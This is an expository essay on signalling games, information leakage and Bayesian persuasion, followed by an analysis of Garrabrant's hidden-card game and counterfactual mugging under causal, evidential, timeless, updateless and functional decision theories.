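# What an agent's visible choices reveal, and what it should conceal

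## How a choice gives away a secret

In game theory, a signalling game is an interaction in which one party knows something that another does not, and the second party draws conclusions from what the first one does. A long warranty suggests that the manufacturer expects few repairs. A driver who chooses partial insurance is probably careful. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) uses the term narrowly for a class of two-player games and more widely for any strategic setting where people can infer hidden information from each other's actions. The wider sense covers much of law, politics and commerce. In all these settings, the informed party must decide whether to let her conduct vary with what she knows or to behave the same way whatever the secret is.

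The theory goes back to *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which models workers who differ in productivity and employers who can see only their schooling. Because schooling is easier for more productive workers, they can get enough of it to set themselves apart. Employers then pay educated workers more, even if the schooling added nothing to their output.

An agent's *type* is what she privately knows about herself or her situation, such as the card in her hand, the price she would pay, her political views, or her disposition to keep a promise. The *observer* is whoever sees her choice, or can predict it, and draws conclusions about her type. He starts with a *prior*, a probability for each type she might have, and ends with a *posterior*, his probability for each type after seeing the choice. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, possibly chosen at random, to each type she might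 have. Most of the policy covers types she doesn't have, but the observer needs all of it to interpret a single choice because he doesn't know which type is hers.

### The traveller's umbrella

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a traveller has or hasn't heard a forecast of rain this morning. She takes an umbrella with probability 0.9 if she has heard one and 0.2 if she hasn't. Over 200 such mornings, she hears a forecast on 100 and carries the umbrella on 90 of those, and she carries it on 20 of the other 100. She had heard a forecast on 90 of the 110 mornings when she carries the umbrella, so seeing it raises the observer's probability that she heard one from 1/2 to 9/11, about 0.82. She had heard a forecast on only 10 of the 90 mornings when she doesn't carry it, so seeing no umbrella lowers his probability to 1/9.

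This is Bayes' rule. Write p(t) for the prior probability of type t, π(s | t) for the probability that the policy gives to act s when the type is t, and μ(t | s) for the posterior. Then

μ(t | s) = π(s | t) p(t) / P(s), where P(s) = Σ π(s | t′) p(t′), summed over every type t′.

*Leakage* is the change from prior to posterior that a choice causes. Here the probability rises from 1/2 to 9/11 or falls to 1/9. Computer scientists who study leaky systems usually want one number for a whole policy. *Leakage and Protocol Composition in a Game-Theoretic Perspective* (2018) measures leakage as the difference or the ratio between the secret's "vulnerability" after the observation and before it. One common measure of vulnerability is the observer's chance of guessing the secret on the first try. That chance is 0.5 before he looks at the traveller. Afterwards he guesses "forecast" if he sees the umbrella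 and "no forecast" if he doesn't, and he is right on 170 of the 200 mornings, or 0.85. The policy's leakage is therefore 0.35 as a difference or 1.7 as a ratio.

All of this assumes that the observer knows the policy. According to *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* (2018), the amount of leakage depends crucially on whether an attacker knows which channel (in effect, which policy) produced the output he sees. Suppose the observer in the umbrella example thinks the traveller is equally likely to follow the opposite rule, carrying an umbrella with probability 0.2 after a forecast of rain and 0.9 otherwise. He then expects an umbrella with probability 0.55 on both kinds of morning, so he learns nothing about the forecast from seeing one.

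If the traveller carries the umbrella every day, her types are *pooling*: they choose alike, so an observer learns nothing and the posterior equals the prior. The same is true if she decides by tossing the same coin every morning, whatever the forecast. If she carries the umbrella exactly when she has heard a forecast of rain, her types are *separating*, and anyone who sees her choice learns whether she heard one. The 0.9 and 0.2 policy lies between these, and Wolitzky (2024) calls such equilibria semi-separating in *Lecture 3* of his game theory course at MIT. Pooling usually has a drawback, which here is carrying an umbrella on mornings when she has no reason to expect rain.

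### Posteriors average to the prior

On 110 of the 200 mornings the observer ends at 9/11, and on the other 90 at 1/9. The average is (90 + 10)/200, which is 1/2, exactly where he started. The same holds for any policy and any prior:

Σ P(s) μ(t | s) = p(t), summed over every act s,

because multiplying the posterior by P(s) leaves π(s | t) p(t), and the probabilities of a type's various acts add up to one. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, call a spread of posteriors with this property "Bayes plausible". They also prove the converse: any spread that averages to the prior can arise from some way of generating evidence. A rational observer's beliefs obey this one restriction and no other.

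The restriction matters when the agent cares how she looks. Suppose the traveller wants to be seen as someone who follows the forecasts. On mornings when she has heard one, the observer assigns an average probability of about 0.75 to her having heard it. On other mornings, the average is about 0.25. If she had pooled, it would have been 0.5 on both. Any gain for one type in the observer's estimate is offset by a loss for another, when each type is weighted by how common it is.

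Leakage can still benefit the agent, because the averaging property limits the observer's beliefs and the agent's payoff need not be linear in those beliefs. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if she thinks guilt at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who wants convictions chooses how to investigate and must report the result in full. The judge would convict nobody with no evidence and 30 per cent of defendants with perfect evidence. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones, so 60 per cent of defendants are incriminated, half of them guilty. The judge convicts them all, and she can do no better even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Her posterior probability of guilt is 0.5 for the 60 per cent and 0 for the rest, which averages to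 0.3, as the averaging property requires.

The gain comes from the jump in her behaviour at 0.5. More generally, full disclosure is best for the sender if the sender's payoff curves upward (is convex) as the receiver's belief rises, and silence is best if it curves downward (is concave). If the payoff is a straight line, the policy makes no difference on average. Many disputes about openness and secrecy depend, usually implicitly, on the shape of this curve.

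### Choosing before or after the secret is known

Let a be the observer's response, and let u(t, s, a) be the agent's payoff when her type is t, she does s, and he responds with a. We can judge her action in two ways.

In *interim choice*, an agent knows its own type and chooses the best act for itself, treating the observer's interpretation of choices as fixed. If the observer responds to each act s with a(s), an agent of type t picks the s that maximises u(t, s, a(s)).

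*Ex ante choice* means choosing the policy that is best on average over all types, counting how the observer will read it. The agent picks π to maximise

Σ p(t) π(s | t) u(t, s, a_π(s)), summed over every type t and act s.

The standards differ only in the subscript on a_π, which indicates the observer's best response to posteriors he computes from π itself. If the policy changes, his interpretation of every act may change too. The maximum of this sum is the *commitment payoff*, the most an agent could get on average if she could bind herself to a policy the observer knows.

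Without such a binding, game theorists usually look for a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, a set of strategies and beliefs in which every type chooses its best act and beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. In symbols, a policy π, responses a(s) and posteriors μ form one when

- π(s | t) > 0 only if s maximises u(t, s, a(s));
- a(s) is the observer's best response given the belief μ(· | s);
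- μ(t | s) = π(s | t) p(t) / P(s) whenever P(s) > 0.

The first condition is interim choice, which each type applies separately. The last condition doesn't cover acts that no type ever takes, because Bayes' rule would divide by zero. After such an act, the observer may believe anything, as long as his response fits the belief. Wolitzky attributes the large number of equilibria in many signalling games to this freedom. For example, a traveller may keep a pointless habit only because the observer would assume the worst if he departed from it.

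The agent's average payoff in any equilibrium cannot exceed her commitment payoff, provided the observer settles ties in her favour, because she could always bind herself to the equilibrium policy and draw the same responses. It is often lower, and Boleslavsky and Shadmehr (2023), in *Signaling with Commitment*, give an example that shows why. An organisation receives a grievance, learns whether it is valid, and then either pays for a remedy or dismisses the case. Donors and other stakeholders see only the decision, for reasons of confidentiality. They retaliate if they think the organisation has probably mishandled the case. Dismissal is worth 1 to the organisation, a remedy is worth 0, and retaliation lowers its payoff by less than 1.

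The paper keeps the remaining quantities general, but an example with numbers makes the mechanism easier to see. Suppose 60 grievances in 100 are invalid, retaliation costs 0.5, and stakeholders tolerate a dismissal only if they think the grievance was at least 80 per cent likely to be invalid. If an organisation dismisses everything, only 60 per cent of the dismissed grievances are invalid, so it suffers retaliation every time and gets 0.5 per case. If it instead binds itself to remedy 25 of the 40 valid grievances and dismiss the other 75 cases, 60 of those 75 are invalid. That is exactly 80 per cent, so nobody retaliates and the average payoff is 0.75.

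Without a binding procedure, the director has reason to dismiss each of those 25 valid grievances. If stakeholders still read dismissals as they did before, a remedy brings the organisation 0 and a dismissal brings 1. Even with retaliation, a dismissal would bring 0.5. The director therefore dismisses all 25, stakeholders expect this, and the organisation is back at 0.5. The director makes no mistake by the interim standard. The better policy does leave the organisation worse off when a grievance is valid (0.375 on average against 0.5), but it more than makes up for this when a grievance is invalid (1 against 0.5).

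The standards differ because the observer sees acts but not types, so he interprets each act according to the mixture of types that take it. Spence noticed this in his model of the labour market, where employers treat each applicant as the average of all applicants who look the same. When one type joins or leaves that group, the average changes for everyone else in it. Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2014), in *Perception Games and Privacy*, call this an "externality among types". For example, if a card player always shows her high cards, people will infer that any card she hides is low. Interim choice ignores this effect because it holds the observer's interpretation fixed, whereas ex ante choice fully accounts for it.

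How much the agent must give up to shift that reading depends on what else she can show. Boleslavsky and Shadmehr find that if the organisation could also commit to publishing notes on the merits of each case, it would go back to dismissing every grievance and use the notes to persuade. With the numbers above, it would then get 0.875. It granted remedies only to inform the stakeholders, and the notes would do that with less loss to the organisation. Boleslavsky and Shadmehr use this result to argue for confidentiality rules on grounds that have little to do with privacy: if the organisation can't publish notes, it has to grant remedies to be believed.

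If an agent already knows her type when she announces a policy, the announcement is itself a visible choice, and an observer can draw inferences about her type from it. The economist Roger Myerson studied this problem in 1983 for an informed party who proposes the rules for everyone. His principle of inscrutability says that we can assume, without loss of generality, that every type proposes the same rules. Roughly, a single set of rules can have the proposer report her type later and then do whatever that type would have proposed. But *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment* (2022) points out that the principle can fail when the proposal has to replace a status quo, because the proposer may strictly gain by signalling through her proposal. Ex ante reasoning is therefore most secure when the agent, or whoever designed her, settled the policy before the secret existed.

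### Why leakage might matter to the agent

So far the observer's belief has mattered because he acts on it. Employers set wages, stakeholders retaliate, a judge convicts. When the observer has only a few possible responses, a leak matters only if it moves his belief past a threshold where his response changes. Raising a judge's belief in a defendant's guilt from 0.1 to 0.4 does the defendant no harm, but raising it from 0.49 to 0.5 may get him convicted. An agent with this motive should ask which thresholds lie near the observer's prior, and she can ignore much of the leakage that crosses none of them.

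Other people do not want to be known. In Gradwohl and Smorodinsky's perception games, the agent's payoff depends directly on the observer's belief, so u(t, s, a) becomes u(t, s, μ), and the agent can be harmed even if the observer does nothing. Gradwohl and Smorodinsky admit that the line between the two motives is blurry. Someone who dislikes exposure may be guarding against future dealings that she can't yet describe, relying on her distaste in place of a calculation she can't make. The distinction still matters in practice, because when the belief itself is the harm, there may be no safe region between thresholds, and the observer's promise never to use what he learns is not enough to protect the agent.

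A third concern arises when the observer predicts the agent's rule without seeing any act. The closest standard model is the Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) describes one from network security. A defender chooses the probabilities of placing a few intrusion detectors at different points in a network, and an attacker who has seen those probabilities, but not the placements, decides where to strike. Strictly speaking, nothing leaks, because no act has changed the attacker's beliefs. Yet the defender's payoff depends on her whole policy, including placements she never carries out. Once the attacker has formed his prediction, a defender who reasons at the interim stage will treat it as fixed and put the detectors wherever then looks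 best. If the attacker can foresee that reasoning too, his prediction already accounts for it.

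## A card game in which showing a good card betrays a bad one

In 2018 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a card game simple enough to work out the cost of every policy by hand. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, calls the players Alice and Bob. Alice receives a random card, either High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states p, his probability that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars whichever card she holds. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is High. They play only once. Bob is good at reasoning about Alice, but he sits in another room and can't read her face. If Alice sees that her card is Low, should she show it?

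Bob minimizes his expected loss by stating his true belief. If he thinks High has probability b and states p, he expects to lose b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p², which rearranges to (p − b)² + b(1 − b). He can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p = b. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper when only the honest forecast gives the forecaster the best expected score. Some rules that look just as reasonable are not strictly proper. If Bob lost the absolute difference between p and the truth (counting High as 1 and Low as 0), he would do best to state 1 whenever he thought High more likely and 0 whenever he thought Low more likely, as *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

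Garrabrant also rules out side deals, which would otherwise be worth making. Suppose Alice hides her card and Bob's honest answer is 1/2. She could pay him ten cents to say 1/4 instead. Not counting the payment, this would raise his expected loss by 6.25 cents and reduce her loss by 18.75 cents, so both would gain from the deal.

### What each policy costs

If Alice shows a Low card, p falls to 0 and she loses nothing, which is the best result the game allows. But the same reasoning applies every time she holds Low, so if Bob knows how she reasons, he takes any hidden card to be High and states 1. She then loses a full dollar whenever she is dealt High. Demski and Garrabrant remark that she might as well show the High card too, since hiding it reveals it just as reliably. Showing only Low cards loses her nothing on half the deals and a dollar on the other half, or 50 cents on average. If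 she never shows a card, Bob stays at 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time.

She could also hide some cards at random. Let h be the probability that she hides a High card and l the probability that she hides a Low one. A hidden card is then High with probability h/(h + l), and as long as she sometimes hides a card, her average loss is

½ [1 − hl/(h + l)].

The fraction hl/(h + l) grows as either probability grows, so she does best by setting both to 1. The table gives the loss in dollars for several policies, including the three under which Bob learns everything.

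| Policy | Bob's p when the card is hidden | Average loss with Low | Average loss with High | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never show | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Show Low half the time, never High | 2/3 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Show either card half the time | 1/2 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Show only Low | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Show only High | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Always show | (no hidden cards) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

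In the second row, Alice hides all 100 High cards and 50 of the 100 Low ones over 200 deals. Two thirds of the hidden cards are High, so she loses 4/9 of a dollar on each of those 150 deals and nothing on the other 50. Her average loss over all 200 deals is 1/3 of a dollar. She loses less by showing some Low cards than by showing them all, but still more than by showing none.

Judged before the deal, Alice's best policy is therefore never to show her card. If she is then dealt Low, she loses 25 cents that she could have kept by showing it. The benefit goes to her *counterfactual self*, the Alice who would have been dealt High, who loses 25 cents instead of a dollar. Bob loses 25 cents per deal under this policy, but would lose nothing if she showed her Low cards.

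Hiding also costs Alice less than full disclosure when the cards are not equally likely. If High has prior probability q, hiding costs her q² dollars per deal on average and full disclosure costs q dollars. When one card in ten is High, that is 1 cent against 10, and when nine in ten are High, it is 81 cents against 90. The gap, q(1 − q), is widest at even odds, where Bob has the most to learn. For policies in between, Alice's average cost is the average of p², where p is Bob's posterior probability that the card is High. Because his posteriors average to the prior, this equals q² plus their variance, so any information she leaks raises her average cost by that variance. If she shows half her Low cards at even odds, the variance is 1/12, and her average cost rises from 1/4 to 1/3 of a dollar.

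### The shape of the loss

Hiding is better for Alice because her loss is squared. Suppose that she instead loses f(p) for some other rising function f, with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. Under full disclosure her average loss is q whatever the function, because she loses 1 on the High cards and nothing on the Low ones. If she hides, her loss is f(q). So hiding is better if the curve of f lies below the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) at q, and full disclosure is better if it lies above.

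- With a loss of p², the curve sags below the line, and at even odds hiding costs 0.25 against 0.50.
- With a loss of p, the curve is the line, and every policy costs 0.50.
- With a loss of √p, the curve bulges above the line, so hiding costs about 0.71 and showing costs 0.50.

Jensen's inequality extends this to policies that reveal only part of the secret. The average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, and the reverse holds for a concave function. Bob's posteriors average to q under any policy, so f(q) is the least Alice can lose on average if the loss is convex, and the most if it is concave. This is the curvature rule of Bayesian persuasion with the signs reversed, since a loss is a negative payoff, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) confirms that the rule holds for any prior. A loss that is convex in some places and concave in others may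 favour partial disclosure.

Someone who can tolerate being suspected of an unpopular opinion, but would suffer badly if everyone knew she held it, has a convex loss and a reason to keep quiet. An applicant for a job open only to people under no suspicion has a concave loss. A little suspicion has already done most of the damage to her, so she would gain more by being cleared than she would lose by being exposed.

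Once Alice has seen a Low card, she does best to show it under all three losses, because each loss rises with p. With p or √p, doing so doesn't raise her average loss. Only with the convex loss does it conflict with the policy she would have chosen beforehand. Kamenica and Gentzkow avoid the conflict by assuming that the sender can't conceal or distort the evidence once its result is known. Alice can conceal her card after looking at it, so she can use the curvature rule to decide which policy she prefers beforehand, but the rule doesn't give her a reason to keep to that policy.

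Bob's incentives also matter, because Alice's loss depends on what he states. Suppose three cards in five are High and Bob's loss is the distance between his answer and the truth, so he states only 0 or 1. If Alice never shows a card, he says 1 and she loses a dollar every time. If she shows slightly more than a third of her High cards, slightly more than half of the cards she hides are Low, and Bob says 0 for all of them. She then loses only on the High cards she showed, a little over 20 cents per deal. She does best by showing some of her bad cards, much as the organisation with the confidential grievances did best by remedying some of the valid ones. A strictly proper rule prevents this by making Bob's answer change smoothly with his belief.

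### How well Bob has to know Alice

Demski and Garrabrant assume that Bob is good at reasoning about Alice, and they don't vary his skill. The following calculation extends their game and is not one of their results. Suppose the two cards are equally likely and Bob detects Alice's policy with probability r. Otherwise, he interprets a hidden card the same way whatever her policy is.

A naive Bob draws no conclusion from a hidden card and keeps his estimate at 1/2. If Alice always hides her card, she loses 0.25 whether or not he detects her policy. If she shows only Low, she loses nothing with a Low card, but with a High card she loses 1 if he detects the policy and 0.25 if he doesn't. Her average loss is then (1 + 3r)/8, where r is the probability that he detects it. This is less than 0.25 when r is below 1/3, so in that case she should show her Low cards rather than hide everything.

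A suspicious Bob assumes that anyone who hides a card has High. Showing only Low costs her $0.50 against him at any value of r, since he reads a hidden card as High whether or not he detects her policy. Hiding everything costs $0.25 when he detects the policy and $1 when he doesn't. Since he detects it with probability r, the average cost is 1 − 3r/4, which is less than $0.50 only when r is above 2/3. More generally, if a Bob who doesn't detect the policy gives High a probability of s when he sees no card, hiding everything costs her less when r exceeds 2s²/(1 + 2s²). This threshold rises with s, so the more suspicious Bob is by default, the more likely he must be to detect her policy for hiding everything to be the better choice.

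These thresholds come from comparing only two policies, and near them Alice does better by hiding only some of her Low cards. At r = 1/3 with the naive Bob, hiding everything and showing every Low card both give a loss of 0.25. Hiding about 41 per cent of the Low cards reduces the loss to roughly 0.236, if Bob knows this frequency when he detects the policy. Against the naive Bob, Alice should show every Low card if r is below 1/5, hide every Low card if r is above 1/2, and mix between those values. For the suspicious Bob, the limits are 1/2 and 4/5.

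The argument for secrecy depends mostly on the assumption that Bob knows Alice's policy, because hiding a Low card helps her counterfactual self only if he knows that she hides Low cards. If he doesn't know her policy, hiding a Low card loses her 25 cents, or a dollar if he is suspicious, and gains her nothing. Against a naive Bob who never detects her policy, showing Low cards costs her an average of 12.5 cents per deal, half of what her best policy costs against a Bob who knows it. She can do that well only because his beliefs no longer average to the prior. He gives High a probability of 0 on half the deals and 1/2 on the rest, an average of 1/4, although half the cards are High.

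Demski and Garrabrant say that before the game Alice would want to commit *visibly* to hiding her card. The commitment has to be visible because a private one, though it may change what she does, doesn't change r.

Analysts of poker often let the opponent know the player's strategy too, but they do it to test the strategy. In *When to Hold Em* (2021), the first player writes a program to play for her, and an expert opponent reads it before writing his own. *When to Hold Em* concedes that this seems unfair but defends it as fairly realistic, because players watch and learn from one another. When two players' gains and losses cancel, the best randomised strategy guarantees as much whether or not the opponent has read it. In Alice's game they don't cancel, as the profitable side deal showed, and she does better when Bob knows her policy of hiding than when he has to guess.

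### Who creates the dilemma

*Counterintuitive Counterfactual Strategies* (2014) describes an earlier game, "stormy fate", that shows how much this difference matters. A coin decides whether the sea will be calm or stormy. An attacker gives up 11 points to learn which, then attacks a city by land or by sea. The defender sees only where the attack comes from, and decides whether to fight or run. In a storm, the attacker scores lower by sea than by land, by 10 points if the defender runs and 20 if he fights. Yet if she sails only in calm weather, the defender can infer from her ships that the sea is calm. He then runs from every sea attack and fights every land attack, which holds her to an average of −1. If she also sails into one storm in three, he no longer gains by running from her ships, and she averages +2/3.

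The essay presents the sailors who die in the storm as a sacrifice for a battle that never took place, made so that the defender would have stood and fought had the sea been calm. That is true if he fights every time. But the attacker's strategy leaves him indifferent between fighting and running from ships, and in the game's equilibrium he runs from two sea attacks in three. The attacker then expects −11 in a storm whichever way she goes, so she loses nothing by sailing. Alice's position is harder because, even after Bob has responded perfectly to her policy of hiding, she could save 25 cents by showing the Low card.

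Demski and Garrabrant call Alice's card game equivalent to counterfactual mugging. In that problem, a predictor tosses a coin. On one outcome it asks for money, and on the other it rewards anyone it predicts would have paid. Garrabrant prefers the card game because it takes the agency away from the predictor. Someone asked to pay in counterfactual mugging may reject the story or suspect that the predictor is trying to trick her. In the card game, Bob only wants to be accurate, and Alice creates the dilemma herself by wanting to be able to keep a secret.

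The card game also makes it clearer what the mugger has to know to work out what someone would have done in a situation that never arose. Bob needs to know only Alice's policy, which he would need to interpret a hidden card in any signalling game. In a single game played from separate rooms, he can infer that policy only from what he already knows about her. A sceptic who would show the card to a stranger in a truly isolated game may be assuming a low r. Bob needn't be a perfect predictor to change that answer. If a naive Bob recognises Alice's policy half the time, it is already best for her to hide every card.

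## Whether to keep the secret after seeing the card

Alice turns over her card and finds that it is Low. Before the deal, she wanted to be someone who hides Low cards. Now hiding this one will cost her 25 cents, and showing it will cost nothing. Being someone who hides Low cards would have benefited her only if she had drawn High. Should she still hide her card?

The answer depends on how a rational agent should weigh options, which philosophers have disputed since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. In it, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both.

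### Five decision theories

A decision theory is a rule for working out what each option is worth. Let x be what the agent has observed, a be an act, V be her payoff, and C(x) be the output of her decision procedure after she observes x. E[V | …] is her expected payoff given whatever follows the bar. The operator do(), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets a variable to a chosen value and changes only what depends on it.

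- Under *causal decision theory* she maximises E[V | do(a), x]. She counts what the act would bring about and holds everything else fixed. In Newcomb's problem she takes both boxes, because the money is already in place and the second box adds $1,000 either way.
- Under *evidential decision theory* she maximises E[V | a, x], which means choosing the act that would be the best news. She takes one box, since one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000.
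- Under *timeless decision theory* she maximises E[V | do(C(x) = a), x]. She thinks of herself as a computation and asks what would follow, wherever anyone runs or predicts that computation, if it had a different output. She takes one box because the predictor's forecast depends on the output.
- Under *updateless decision theory* she maximises E[V | C(x) = a], using the probabilities she had before she observed x. She takes one box, since that output makes a full box likelier.
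- Under *functional decision theory* she maximises E[V | do(C(x) = a)], again with her earlier probabilities. She takes one box for the same reason as the timeless agent.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the causal, evidential and functional rules in nearly this form. The timeless rule condenses the proposal in *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010). The updateless rule comes from *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. The notation follows *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025).

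The important difference is where x appears. In the first three rules, x comes at the end, so the agent discards every possibility her observation excludes. In the last two, x appears only inside C(x), so her observation determines which output she is choosing but doesn't change the probability of any possibility.

### What each theory implies for a Low card

Let b be the probability of High that Bob states when he sees no card. A causal decision theorist treats b as fixed. If she holds Low, hiding costs her b² dollars and showing costs nothing, so she shows the card unless b is zero, in which case she is indifferent. If she holds High, showing costs a dollar and hiding costs at most that, so she hides. Bob can work this out, so he states 1 when he sees no card.

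An evidential decision theorist treats her choice as evidence about b. Hiding a Low card would be evidence that she is someone who hides Low cards, and therefore that Bob, who reasons well about her, states 1/2. She would then lose 25 cents, which is less than she would lose if b were 1. But showing the card is certain to cost her nothing, and hiding it can't do better than that, whatever it indicates about Bob.

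A timeless decision theorist also recognises that the output "hide" would move b from 1 to 1/2, which would save her 75 cents if she held a High card. But she has conditioned on holding Low, so she gives that saving probability zero and shows the card. Yudkowsky noticed this weakness in 2009. In *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, he discusses a coin toss with the same structure and thinks the agent should act as if she didn't know how the coin fell, but he admits that he has no general rule that yields this answer. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he writes that Dai and another LessWrong contributor, Vladimir Nesov, may have solved one of the theory's open problems with their updateless theory.

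Dai's agent asks what would happen, in every world it cares about, if it gave a certain output whenever it received a given input. It never conditions on having received that input. For Alice, the input is Low and the worlds are the two possible deals. Suppose she would hide a High card. If her output for Low is "hide", Bob states 1/2 on either deal and she loses 25 cents. If her output is "show", she loses 50 cents on average, so she hides the Low card.

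The usual summary of functional decision theory leaves open whether an agent discards the possibilities her observations exclude. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe an agent who considers which output of her decision function would give the best outcome, which is compatible with either answer. Yudkowsky and Soares are explicit that an observation changes which variable their agent intervenes on, and that she doesn't condition on it. They illustrate this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing both full. An agent looking at two full boxes still values one-boxing at about $990,000 and two-boxing at about $11,000, because both sums include the chance of an empty box. Under this rule, Alice makes the updateless calculation and hides the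 card.

Both calculations assumed that she would hide a High card. If she is certain that she would show it, Bob will read every hidden card as Low, so hiding a Low card loses her 50 cents on average, the same as showing both cards. She gains nothing by changing what she does with only one of the cards, but hiding both would save her 25 cents per deal. If she has any doubt that she would show a High card, hiding the Low card is better.

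Dai found worse problems than this one. For example, an agent chooses between a green and a red button twice, with no memory of the first choice. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red, and can end up with $5 instead of $10. In 2010 Dai therefore revised the theory so that the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues call the two versions UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1. Yudkowsky and Soares also say in a footnote that they prefer a version of their own theory that compares policies.

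To hide a Low card, Alice has to treat Bob's reading as depending on her choice and keep counting the High card after she has ruled it out. A causal decision theorist does neither, and evidential and timeless decision theorists do only the first. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) accordingly describes functional decision theory, as originally defined, as updatelessness combined with a different notion of causality. The paper also warns that choosing a policy is not enough if the agent conditions on her observation first. If Alice looks for the best policy given that her card is Low, she will pick one that shows Low cards. Averaging over both deals is not enough either if she treats b as fixed, because showing Low cards then still saves her b² in half the deals.

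### Counterfactual mugging

The coin toss that puzzled Yudkowsky is *counterfactual mugging*, a problem Nesov devised in 2009. Demski and Garrabrant consider it equivalent to the card game. A reliable and honest predictor, usually called Omega, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

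Dai writes this as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. An agent that pays ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while one that refuses keeps $100 either way. The agent also has to estimate how accurate the predictor is. Paying is worthwhile if it raises the chance of the reward by more than one percentage point, so a predictor who is right 51 per cent of the time is accurate enough.

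| Counterfactual mugging | Card game |
|---|---|
| The coin lands heads | Alice holds Low |
| The coin lands tails | Alice holds High |
| Paying on heads costs $100 | Hiding Low costs 25 cents |
| Refusing costs nothing | Showing Low costs nothing |
| Omega predicts what she would do on heads | Bob knows what she would do with Low |
| A payer receives $10,000 on tails | Someone who hides Low saves 75 cents with High |
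| Paying gains $4,950 per toss on average | Hiding Low saves 25 cents per deal on average |

The card game doesn't match the mugging exactly. Alice would also have a choice to make with High, whereas the agent in the mugging has none on tails, so the mugging can't produce the tie between two selves who both show the card. The mugging also offers a hundred dollars for each dollar paid, while the card game offers only three, so Bob has to know Alice much better than Omega has to know the agent.

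Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* distinguishes timeless from updateless decision theory by the problems each can handle. Timeless theory handles problems where the agent's payoff depends only on how she responds to what she actually observes, while updateless theory also handles problems where her payoff depends on how she would have responded to a different observation.

### Paying for a self who does not exist

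Many philosophers think the updateless verdict is plainly wrong. Functional decision theory can require an agent to make sacrifices for versions of herself she has no reason to think exist, and William MacAskill considers this a decisive objection, according to *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, calls such advice "insane". In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill writes that many people in the rationality community (the circle around LessWrong) take the theory very seriously, but academic decision theorists do not.

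In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz accepts that one-boxers usually end up far richer in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. But he doesn't think this makes their choice rational, since anyone who sees two full boxes is certain to get $1,000 more by taking both.

This objection is stronger against Alice. In the transparent problem, people disposed to take both boxes rarely see a full one, so one-boxers can at least point to their million. Alice's card is random, and her disposition doesn't affect whether it is High or Low. Among people who hold Low, those who show it always do better than those who hide it. Yudkowsky and Soares defend their theory mainly by claiming that its followers get more utility, which is true of Alice only on average over both cards.

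They also argue that if it is rational to precommit, it should be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Before the deal, Alice would have paid up to 25 cents for a visible commitment to hide her card. If she is someone who would hide it anyway, she gets the benefit without paying or having to foresee the game. A sceptic can reply that Alice made no commitment, and that wishing she had made one doesn't bind her.

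Their third argument is that an Alice who updates on her card would pay not to see it. If she plays without looking, and Bob knows this, she hides the card and loses 25 cents. If she looks, she will show the card if it is Low, and she loses 50 cents on average. She would therefore pay up to 25 cents not to look. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that a rational agent should expect to suffer from learning something. I am less alarmed, because the harm comes from Bob's response to what she knows, as it often does in games: he treats a player who has looked differently from one who hasn't.

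Another reply is that if Omega predicts by running a detailed simulation, an agent who sees heads can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. If she is, the real coin landed tails and her answer decides whether the real agent gets $10,000. Even a causal decision theorist should then pay if she cares about the real agent's money and thinks the chance that she is the simulation exceeds 1 in 101. But this changes the problem, because the reward is now in a world she might be in. It also helps little in Alice's case, since Bob can work out her policy without simulating her.

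### Whether the defence is circular

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives a general argument for choosing policies. An agent who selects the best policy does at least as well as one who conditions on her observations, because she can select the policy that conditions on every observation if that is best. She sometimes does better, because the other agent can't always imitate the best policy.

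This is correct if we score both agents by their average before the observation. But the two sides disagree about whether someone who has seen a Low card should still care about that average. If we score Alice by what she knows now, she does 25 cents better by showing the card, so each side is right by its own standard.

The sceptic's favourite argument has the same fault. Whatever b is, showing a Low card is no worse than hiding it, so showing appears to dominate. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that holding b fixed while varying the act is how the causal theorist evaluates acts. Every method of imagining alternatives has its own notion of dominance, so none of these notions can serve as a neutral test.

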